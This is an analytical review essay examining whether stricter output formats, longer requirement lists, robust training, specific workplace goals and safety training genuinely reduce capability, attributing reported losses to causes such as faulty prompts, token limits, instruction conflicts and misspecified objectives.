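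These results are good evidence that requiring a simple schema doesn't cause a large, general loss of accuracy in GPT-4o, but they don't show that every effect was zero. On one set of questions about computer operations, JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so a loss of the same size could also have gone undetected. Yuan and colleagues also used a much simpler schema than Fan's full one, on which GPT-4o lost about 12 points.

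### Assigning the losses to causes

The later experiments make it possible to identify several causes of the original result:

| Cause | Clearest case | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions | Llama 3 8B on Last Letter | 8% with the original JSON-mode prompt, 77% after Kurt's repairs |
| Answer before reasoning | GPT-3.5 on Last Letter | 2% in JSON mode, 57% in free text |
| Scoring | Competition maths | 3.5 of the 10.1 points first measured |
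| Token limit | Haiku 4.5 with the full schema | 52.5% with the short limit, 84.0% with the long one |
| Reasoning and formatting at once | Six open-weight models | Up to 3.9 points on average |
| Constrained decoding | Six open-weight models | 1.6 points on average |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they can't be added together. But they suggest that strictness had little to do with the most dramatic results in the original study. Llama's collapse in JSON mode came mainly from a prompt that omitted the format, and GPT-3.5's came at least partly from answering too early. Parsing errors explain a large part of Claude 3 Haiku's loss on GSM8K. Token limits are known to matter only in Fan's experiments, but they could affect any study in which a format makes responses longer.

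The performance loss from reasoning and formatting at once is harder to isolate. The 3.9-point estimate is an upper limit because it includes any effect of a longer prompt, and Lee and colleagues ran no matched prose control for that. Fan ran one, but only with a very large schema. Together, the two studies are good evidence that this loss exists, though its size clearly depends on the model and on how demanding the format is.

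Strict formats may do harm through some of these causes, since long schemas use up tokens and JSON mode may encourage a model to answer too early. A developer who can't raise the token limit should count truncated answers against the schema. But a higher limit or a schema that puts reasoning first fixes the problem without loosening the format, so these losses don't show that strictness weakens reasoning.

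### What remains for strictness itself

Firm enforcement seems to do little harm on its own. The open-weight models lost 1.6 points on average with it, and Llama did slightly better with it in Kurt's tests. The effect may depend on training. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not learned to follow instructions, but often harmed instruction-tuned models on text-generation tasks.

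The average effect is small, but some exceptions are large. With constrained decoding in XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition maths fell by 59 points, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. The same XML prompts without enforcement lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points, and enforced JSON did not lower it. Enforcement clearly caused the drop, but the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% on an identical enforced prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output had focused on JSON.

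Enforcement does the most harm when the format leaves no room for reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to respond with only a function call, it scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text. When the model could choose whether to use the function, it mostly didn't, and scored 57%. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only a limited class of problems. The proof applies however well the model follows instructions, so it supports a version of the claim that isn't limited to current training methods. But it doesn't apply to a format with a long enough field for reasoning, even if software strictly enforces the syntax.

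Elaborate schemas may also lower accuracy. The best evidence is that GPT-4o-mini scored 19 points lower with one than with matched prose, but that result comes from one older model and 100 maths problems. The schemas that Fan compared also differed in length, number of fields and depth of nesting at the same time. A better test would keep the requested content the same, vary only the structure, run each version with and without enforcement, and allow enough tokens for every response to finish.

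## Worked case: do longer lists of requirements make language models worse?

Fan's longest schema contained many requirements, as do the prompts behind many commercial products, which can include dozens about content, tone and format. If a model follows each requirement less reliably as the list grows, that is a drawback of precision even when every requirement is correct.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task, some from published prompts and others suggested by a language model. For example, travel advice had to mention visa requirements, and product descriptions had to avoid Markdown. A script or a language model checked whether the output met each requirement, and a person who reviewed a sample of the language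 model's judgments agreed with 95.6% of them.

Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt listed 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%.

### The answer depends on what is scored

These figures cover only the requirements in the prompt, but a designer who wants all 20 also cares about the ones left out. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but in the worst case the rate fell by 93.1 percentage points.

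Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o meets unstated requirements 70% of the time:

| Requirements stated | Rate for stated ones | Rate for unstated ones | Met out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 70% | 14.3 (71%) |
| 19 | 85.0% | 70% | 16.9 (84%) |

The rate at which the model meets stated requirements falls by almost 14 percentage points, but the response meets two or three more of the designer's 20 requirements. A study would therefore report a loss if it scored only the stated requirements and a gain if it scored all 20. With these numbers, the long list is worse only if the model meets unstated requirements more than about 84% of the time. Yang and colleagues put that rate at 59.5% on average in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning.

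Some studies use a stricter measure, counting a response as a success only if it meets every requirement. This success rate tends to fall as the list grows, even if the requirements don't interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates for six rules of programming style. Given one rule at a time, GPT-4o followed three of them every time and the others 99.2%, 86.8% and 79.4% of the time. If it followed each rule just as often when given all six, and its failures were independent, it would follow all six only 68% of the time.

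### Leaving out the right requirements

The scoring example favours long lists, but it treats all requirements alike. Yang and colleagues also tried choosing which ones to state. Starting with prompts that listed 19 requirements, they used a program to search for the subset that gave Llama-3.3-70B the best average score over all the requirements, stated or not. A second program, COPRO-R, reworded the prompts instead, using the same scores as feedback.

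| Task | 19 requirements | Chosen subset | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Travel advice | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Choosing a subset of the requirements improved the average by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by 41–45%, which is evidence against listing everything. The search dropped about half of the requirements overall and 77% of those about format. Models often meet format requirements by default, so stating them was redundant, and a shorter prompt could still get the benefit of stating the others. Dropping requirements at random would probably do worse.

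However, most of the improvement came from the product descriptions, and the gains on the other two tasks were very small. The requirements for the product descriptions included avoiding Markdown, avoiding special characters, and making key information easy to skim. Some of the gain may therefore have come from removing a conflict between requirements rather than from reducing the number of requirements.

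Rewording did better on average, gaining 5.8 points. For code explanations, the reworded prompts were almost as long as the originals (337 tokens compared with 342) but scored about 9 points higher. They grouped related requirements, merged some and occasionally dropped one. So at least part of the original loss on that task came from how the prompt presented its requirements rather than how much it required.

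### Requirements that conflict

Two reasonable requirements can be impossible, or nearly impossible, to meet together. A list with such a pair is partly misspecified, because the designer hasn't said which requirement should give way. Yang and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if stating one requirement lowered the rate for the other by more than 5 points, and 11.4% of pairs did conflict. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners could follow conflicted with asking for a description of error handling or of the libraries the code used.

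Some of the largest drops had no obvious conflict between requirements to explain them. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points as the list grew. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to models' limited ability to follow many instructions. They may be right, but the same list also capped explanations at 500 words, which leaves about 26 words for each of 19 requirements. Such a conflict involves the whole list, so checking requirements two at a time could easily miss it.

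Conflicts between instructions can also make benchmark scores much lower than they should be. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) drew random sets from 22 instructions, such as "write valid JSON" and "use at most 50 words", without checking that they were compatible. All three models tested followed about 96% of instructions given one at a time. With 20 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

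But 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions are logically impossible to follow together. Nine of these pairs combine JSON with another instruction, such as using Markdown headings. A set of 20 omits only two of the 22 instructions, so it always includes some impossible pairs. Going by the published list of these pairs, a model could avoid every contradiction by dropping at most four instructions, which would let it follow at least 80% of the set. If it answered in JSON, it could follow no more than 60%. Contradictions could therefore explain most of Sonnet's loss, depending on which instructions it dropped, but they can't explain why GPT-5-mini followed only 20%. Anand and Chattaraj also found fewer conflicting pairs for GPT-5-mini than for the other two models, and attribute its drop to the number of instructions.

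Other pairs of requirements were compatible but still failed together. Sonnet always used exactly five bullet points when that was the only requirement, and always included a section on assumptions when asked only for that. It never did both together, although it could presumably have put the assumptions in a numbered list. About 12% of the compatible pairs failed significantly more often than the results for each requirement alone would predict. These failures reflect limits of the model, since both requirements could have been met.

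Coding agents are a useful comparison because their instructions often come in packages called skills, each covering a type of work. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) tested what happens when a developer installs a second skill. It found that when the second skill did much the same job as the first, the share of runs in which agents used the first fell by 19.9 percentage points. The overlap caused this drop, rather than the mere presence of another skill. The agents didn't fail more tasks as a result, so a test that scored only finished tasks would show almost no loss.

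### Answering before reasoning

A long prompt can also do harm because of one bad instruction. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up check when a ten-line prompt contained instructions to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo then tested the same four steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile in the prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

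Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which supposedly made the model answer before reasoning, much as some JSON formats do. In a separate manual test, one response first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving.

This explanation is plausible for that response, but it doesn't fit most of the scored trials. Only 7 of the 40 responses to the long prompt mentioned anywhere that the car had to be there, so correct reasoning that came too late wasn't the usual problem. "Lead with specifics" also doesn't clearly mean "answer first". Other features of the long prompt could have hurt, including a target of 30–60 words for most answers and an instruction to play a job candidate. The difference between the two profiles suggests that content mattered as well as length, since the instructions around them were the same.

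Jo acknowledges that the study used one question, one family of models and no prompts of intermediate length. An easy next step would be to delete only the suspect instruction. If accuracy recovered, the prompt's length would have contributed little to the failure.

### How much of the loss survives without conflicts

Longer lists still substantially reduce instruction following when researchers remove outright contradictions. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, gave models 538 queries with up to ten instructions each. They chose the details of each instruction to avoid contradictions, such as requiring and forbidding the same word. The share of instructions that Llama-3.3-70B followed still fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten.

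That 22-point loss is slightly larger than the same model's 19-point loss in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which did include conflicts. A loss of this size can therefore occur without conflicts. But the two studies used different instructions, so we can't tell from comparing them what share of a loss comes from conflicts.

Milder conflicts may explain some of the 22 points. For example, a model may struggle to write 300 words without repeating any of them. Elder and colleagues tested the instructions in pairs and gave each prompt a conflict score based on how often at least one instruction in a pair failed. With two instructions, the correlation between this score and the rate of following instructions was −0.79, but with ten it was only −0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between prompts. The score also rises if an instruction is hard to follow on its own, so this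 14% may not all be due to conflict. But the score misses conflicts among three or more instructions, such as limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence.

Models could follow more of these instructions than they did at first. Given ten instructions, Llama-3.3-70B initially followed 66% of them, and 75% after it rewrote its response five times and an exact checker picked the best version. Luck contributes to a best-of-five result, but the improvement shows that some of the failures weren't caused by impossible demands.

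*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) varied the number of conflicts and the number of instructions separately, and measured how often a model followed at least one side of a conflict instead of ignoring both. With eight instructions, going from one conflict to three made no clear difference in any of three model families. With one conflict, going from two instructions to twelve lowered the rate by about 18% for Qwen 3.5 but had no clear effect on Qwen 3 or gpt-oss. Most of Qwen 3.5's drop came from one prompt layout, so this is weak evidence that longer lists hurt models in general.

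### Adding requirements that are already met

None of these tests shows whether a model gets worse at the task itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with a clever design. They took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its own correct answer into five requirements. If a solution happened to use two equations and 80 words, for instance, the new prompt might ask for both. The requirements were therefore almost certainly compatible with each other and with a correct answer. These are the shares of previously solved problems that some of the models solved again:

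| Model | Maths | Multi-step questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% |

This is probably the best evidence that correct detail can reduce capability, but the figures overstate the effect. Qi and colleagues also reworded the maths problems to make them as long as the prompts with requirements, without adding any requirements. Six smaller models then solved an average of 94.6% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 89.4% when the prompts included the requirements. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, but it is about half of the total, so only about 5 points can come from the requirements themselves.

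This control covered only maths, so it is unknown how much of the far larger losses on code would remain under the same control. Some of the failures were correct solutions in the wrong form, such as an answer without its units.

When Qi and colleagues asked models to include between 1 and 16 particular keywords in maths solutions, success fell over roughly the first five keywords and then levelled off, so the loss didn't keep growing with the number of requirements. Models included more than 94% of the keywords on average, so a test that checked only the keywords would have missed the damage to the maths.

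Extra text alone can do harm in long lists too. With 20 instructions, padding the prompt lowered the share that Sonnet 4.6 followed from 63% to 49% in Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, and reordering the instructions lowered it to 50%. Padding and reordering barely affected GPT-5-mini, but the share it followed rose from 20% to 32% when another model rewrote the instructions as an organised checklist. The same rewriting did not help Sonnet.

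### Hundreds of instructions and newer models

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asking 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. Requests to include different words rarely contradict each other, so this comes close to testing the number of instructions alone. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68%. It followed a clearly smaller share of its instructions, but it still included 340 keywords, which is more than the maximum possible score on a list of 300.

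In 2026, the software company Arize ran a version of this test on newer models, and its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports roughly a tenfold improvement in about a year. The company isn't a neutral source, and including keywords is much easier than balancing tone, length and content. But if the result is roughly right, the number of instructions a model can handle depends heavily on the model, and a developer who shortened a prompt for a 2025 model should test the longer version again.

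## How often published claims mix up these causes

Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers blame precision for a loss that has another cause. The closest thing to a count is a literature survey by Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. They use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where developers improve a system on an extra measure, such as fairness or robustness, but make it worse at its main task or on other measures. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly robust to changes in its input, but useless.

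Roth and colleagues searched major AI conferences and journals for papers from 2018 to mid-2023 and found 1,172. Based on their abstracts, 442 proposed a way to measure or improve a property of this kind. To keep the work manageable, the researchers took the five most cited papers for each year in each of three areas (language, vision and everything else). After dropping a few that didn't fit, they had 74.

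Of the 74 papers, 61 reported performance on the main task, including 56 of the 62 that tried to improve the extra measure, so most researchers would have noticed a large loss. But 26 papers contained no analysis of specification overfitting, as the survey defines it.

That definition is demanding enough that a paper reporting one measure of fairness along with overall accuracy counts as having no analysis, even though a big drop in accuracy would be obvious. The strictness is justified because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose a system improves from 90% to 91% on the common cases, which make up 95% of the total, and falls from 80% to 60% on the rare ones. Its overall accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 89.45%.

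The survey can't show how many papers blamed the wrong cause. It didn't record whether researchers tuned each condition separately or whether poor training could explain a drop. Most of the papers proposed or improved a measure, and whether tight objectives reduce capability was outside their scope. Famous papers may also differ from ordinary ones, and the search ended before most of the research on long prompts and output formats came out.

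Only one of the 74 papers gave concrete advice on how developers should use the extra measure. Pfohl and colleagues predicted patients' risk of heart disease and found that building fairness into the training objective usually didn't improve the model's performance or benefit patients more. They recommended training an accurate model and then setting decision thresholds for each group of patients. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* makes a similar argument for predicting illness first and applying the hospital's preferences afterwards.

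The lack of evidence also matters for regulation. Roth and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act implicitly assumes that adapting a system to meet a specification won't harm its overall performance, and their survey gives little reason to rely on that assumption.

### Comparing the individual studies

The table below classifies 17 studies of prompts, formats and rewards. "Yes" in the second column means the study claimed that adding requirements or using a stricter format hurt performance in some way. "Related" means it made a similar claim about something else, such as frequent rewards. "No" means it never claimed a trade-off between precision and capability, so it can't have mixed up the causes of one.

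An arm counts as tuned if the researchers tried to improve its performance separately, for instance by rewording its prompt or choosing training settings for its reward. A question mark means the coding is uncertain, and a dash means the column doesn't apply.

| Study | Claimed a cost? | What varied | Scored on intended task? | Each arm tuned? | Exploration measured? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
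| Tam and colleagues | Yes | Output format and its enforcement | Yes | Partly | – | Mostly faulty prompts, answer order and scoring |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Format request, then enforcement | Yes | Partly | – | Reasoning and formatting at once |
| Fan | Yes | Size of the schema | Yes | Partly | – | Token limit for one model, unknown for another |
| *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* | Yes | Detail in the prompt | Partly | ? | – | Unknown |
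| *Universal Conditional Logic* | Yes | Level of specification | ? | ? | – | Unknown |
| Jo | Yes | Short or long prompt | Yes | No | – | Unknown |
| Yang and colleagues, on prompts | Yes | Number of requirements | Yes | Partly | – | Conflicts, presentation and model limits |
| Anand and Chattaraj | Yes | Number of instructions | No | Partly | – | Contradictions, and sheer number for one model |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes | Requirements already met | Yes | ? | – | Rewording, and the requirements themselves |
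| Akli and colleagues | Yes, sometimes | Requirements deleted | Yes | ? | – | Probably a misleading cue |
| Lehman and Stanley | Related | Closeness or novelty score | Yes | ? | Yes | Exploration |
| Vasan and colleagues | Related | Dense or minimum-time reward | Yes | No | Partly | Optimisation or exploration |
| Pan and colleagues | No | Strength of the agent | Yes | – | ? | Wrong objective |
| Booth and colleagues | No | People's own rewards | Yes | – | – | Wrong objective |
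| Luo and colleagues | No | Accuracy of a dense reward | Yes | ? | ? | Wrong detail |
| Malegaonkar and colleagues | No | Reward in the same task | Yes | ? | Yes | Exploration and memory |
| Yue and colleagues | No | Before and after training | Yes | – | Yes | Fewer kinds of solution, to a disputed extent |

Ten studies claimed that tighter objectives reduce capability. At least seven of them scored the intended task, but none clearly tuned every arm. Four of the ten (Tam and colleagues, Jo, *Universal Conditional Logic* and the air traffic study) attributed the loss to tightness, though their evidence can't separate it from other causes.

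Their conclusions could still be right. Lee and colleagues, Fan, and Qi and colleagues all found some loss that remained after their best controls. The later evidence against Tam and colleagues mostly concerns the size and cause of the losses, and some models do seem to reason a little worse in a strict format.

### Why four in ten is not a base rate

These studies were not a random sample, so they don't show that 40% of such claims confuse precision with something else. Critics are more likely to re-examine a claim if it is surprising or looks doubtful.

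Suppose 1,000 papers claim that tight objectives reduce capability, and 100 of them get the cause wrong. If critics re-examine half of the faulty papers and 5% of the sound ones, they will re-examine 50 faulty papers and 45 sound ones. More than half of the re-examined papers will be faulty, although only 10% of all the papers are.

The bias could also run the other way, because weak studies that nobody has checked may contain many more mistakes than the well-known ones. The coding also involves judgement. Another reader could reasonably count Tam and colleagues' repeated prompt wordings as proper tuning, or give Jo more credit for a follow-up test.

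To estimate how often papers get the cause wrong, researchers could draw a random sample of papers claiming that tighter objectives reduce capability, agree on coding rules in advance and have two people code each paper independently. A sample of 100 would be enough for a rough estimate. If 30 of them got the cause wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

### Specific goals for people

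Psychologists have had a similar dispute about goals at work. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, accept the standard finding that people in hundreds of experiments did better with specific, challenging goals than with vague ones such as "do your best". But the vague goals were also easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from precision.

Ordóñez and colleagues argue that researchers have overlooked serious side effects of goal setting. Sears gave its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Enron gave its executives bonuses for meeting revenue targets, even as the company was failing. A pay expert quoted in the article said the executives were meeting their goals, "but they were the wrong goals".

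These are examples of misspecification. A profit target would have been just as precise as Enron's revenue target, and much closer to what shareholders wanted. The same applies to the New York taxi drivers in the article, most of whom aimed to earn a fixed amount each day. When it rained, they reached that amount quickly and went home, just when customers most needed taxis. A weekly target would be just as precise and would let them work longer on the most profitable days.

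The article also describes an experiment by Staw and Boettger, who asked students to proofread a paragraph with mistakes in both grammar and content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of mistake than students told to correct grammar or students told to correct content. But each specific goal covered only one kind of mistake. "Correct all the mistakes in grammar and content" would be more detailed than either goal and would fit the task.

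Ordóñez and colleagues seem to partly recognise this. The first of the ten questions they suggest managers ask before setting goals is whether the goals are too specific. In response, they advise making sure the goals include every critical component, such as quality as well as quantity, which would usually make the goals longer and more detailed.

Ordóñez and colleagues also argue that someone who concentrates on a performance goal is less likely to try other methods and learn from them. If so, even a correct goal can cause an exploration gap in people, much as some rewards do in robots.

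The best evidence for this comes from comparing different kinds of specific goal. For someone writing timetables, an outcome goal might be to finish ten correct ones, while a learning goal might be to find four ways of fitting the classes together. Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, tested 114 business students on simple and complex scheduling tasks. On the simple task, students given an outcome goal produced significantly more correct schedules than students urged to do their best. Researchers have generally not found this benefit on difficult or unfamiliar tasks, where goals to discover strategies work better.

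In *The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals* (2001), 96 participants had to acquire knowledge before they could schedule classes correctly. Participants with a specific, difficult outcome goal did worse than both those told to do their best and those with a specific, difficult learning goal, so specificity alone can't explain the loss. Without the learning-goal group, the results would have looked like good evidence that precision harms performance.

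In *Learning versus performance goals*, Seijts and Latham (2005) explain that a learning goal shifts attention from the end result to finding effective strategies. They recommend learning goals when people mainly need new knowledge or skills, not just more effort. Their explanation fits the results well, though counting how many strategies people try under each goal would test it more directly.

Locke and Latham, the best-known defenders of goal-setting, responded sharply to the criticism in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), questioning the critics' standards, as the title suggests. In earlier work quoted in *Goals Gone Wild*, they argued that harder goals improve performance as long as people are committed, have the ability and don't face conflicting goals. They also listed ten pitfalls and suggested remedies, such as control systems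 to prevent cheating, but Ordóñez and colleagues consider these remedies too optimistic. The critics' rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), repeats that goal-setting has both benefits and systematic harms, and calls for more research on its full range of effects.

Both sides draw on selective evidence. The critics rely heavily on corporate disasters, which they picked because the goals had gone wrong. They reply that most goal-setting experiments use simple tasks with clear measures of success, such as solving anagrams, where specific goals are least likely to do harm. Neither body of evidence is a good guide to how often specific goals backfire in ordinary workplaces.

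### Robust image classifiers

Someone can often fool an image classifier by changing an image so slightly that people don't notice. A robust classifier resists such changes, and the usual way to train one is to show it the worst changes an attacker could make. Ordinary training minimises the average loss E[L(x, y)], where x is an image, y is its correct label and L is a penalty for getting it wrong. Robust training minimises

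E[max L(x + δ, y)]

where the maximum is over all changes δ up to some size ε. The objective is tighter because the classifier has to be right about every slightly altered version of an image as well as the original. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and researchers disagree about why.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss may be unavoidable. In their example, a classifier has to tell two classes apart using one reliable feature, which points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many features that are each only slightly informative. If there are 10,000 of these weak features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class and with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and points to the correct class more than 99.8% of the time.

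An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 reverses this average, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The attack is too small to affect the reliable feature, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy whether or not anyone attacks. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate), robust accuracy is at most

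pδ / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, the limits are:

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

Better training or more data can't overcome these limits, so the robust objective has a misspecification gap of about 5 points if the designer cares only about unaltered images. If the designer also expects attacks, the same objective may be correct, and the lower accuracy on unaltered images is worth accepting.

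Real images may not resemble this example. Tsipras and colleagues also trained classifiers on real images and found that the effect of robust training on ordinary accuracy depended on the amount of data. Robust training could improve accuracy when training data was scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it once there was enough data.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested the comparison with real images by measuring how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, experimenters typically let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two most similar training images with different labels differed by 0.212 on at least one pixel, so an attacker would have to change each image by more than 0.1 to make them identical. In three other collections, the classes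 were also too far apart for the permitted changes to bridge, by varying margins, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

If classes are separated like this, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and blame current training methods. Their evidence is that robust classifiers do much better on their training images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, one method scored 98.9% on the training images but 84.5% on the test images. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, much of the problem seems to be estimation error.

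They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and often improves its accuracy on new data. On photographs of house numbers, a robust method had scored 92.4% on unaltered images, compared with 95.9% for ordinary training. With dropout, the scores were 95.2% and 96.7%, so the gap shrank from 3.5 points to 1.5. But on CIFAR-10, the best robust method with dropout scored 86.4%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

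This is good evidence that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict on these collections, but it doesn't show that any learner could achieve both. Building the ideal classifier in the proof requires knowing exactly where each class lies, which a finite set of images can't establish. New images could also lie closer together than the ones Yang and colleagues measured, although they argue that such images must be rare.

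Other researchers think the robust objective itself contains mistakes. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the example from Tsipras and colleagues doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. If the reliable feature happens to point to the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak features, all the evidence points to the wrong class, so it seems unreasonable to demand the original answer.

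*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) finds a similar problem with using the same ε everywhere. A large ε creates a conflict for images near the boundary between two classes, while a small one gives up robustness that is easy to achieve elsewhere. Letting ε vary across inputs would resolve this and make the objective more detailed. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) traces part of the trade-off to the usual formula for robust error. A model that gives exactly the right probability for every label doesn't minimise this formula, so the paper proposes a revised one that such a model does minimise.

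Some researchers still defend the idea of an inherent limit. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that the Bayes error limits how accurate a provably robust classifier can be. The Bayes error is the error rate that even the best possible classifier has because the classes overlap. This argument is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, since the limit matters only to the extent that classes really overlap.

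The trade-off persists in practice. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that using a stronger attacker during training lowered one method's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.1% to 77.6%, while raising its accuracy under two kinds of attack by only 1.0 and 0.2 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Developers using today's methods should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, whether or not the loss is inevitable.

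### Safety training and reasoning

Researchers also disagree about whether training a language model to be safe makes it worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had become less safe when developers trained them to reason. Training on safety examples restored much of their safety but lowered their scores on three reasoning benchmarks. The paper compared two sets of examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. SafeChain's answers came from a DeepSeek reasoning model. DirectRefusal improved safety more than SafeChain but also lowered reasoning accuracy more.

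The two sets also differ in how the answers look, so the result may not be a dose effect, in which more safety means less reasoning. A model trained on examples that refuse immediately may also learn to think less about harmless questions. That would be an error in what the examples teach, similar to a JSON format that puts the answer before the reasoning.

*Safety Tax* considers a related explanation, that SafeChain does less damage because its answers resemble what the model would write anyway. However, SafeChain also improved safety less in the model where this resemblance should have helped most than in the others, so the trade-off remained. The paper limits its conclusion to the procedure it tested, safety training after reasoning training, which is sensible because a different procedure might produce the same safety with a smaller loss.

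Later work has tried several alternatives. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method that during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains the model with rewards that a program can check.

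*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Changes in method reduced this loss, and model merging, which combines the parameters of different models, worked best of the remedies they tested. A slight loss remained even with such methods. This suggests that much of the original loss came from how developers trained the models, though it is unclear whether better methods could remove the rest.

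A definition can make this harder to settle by assuming the answer. The same survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *SAVeR²* defines it better, as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, or zero if performance does not drop.

Even this definition attributes every drop to safety training, when some of it may come from further training of any kind. Suppose a model scores 80 on reasoning before safety training and 70 afterwards. If the same amount of training on harmless, unrelated conversations lowers the score to 76, about 4 of the 10 lost points are probably unrelated to safety. Researchers should include this comparison to isolate the effect of safety training. When a new method seems to prevent the drop, they should also check that the model still refuses harmful requests.
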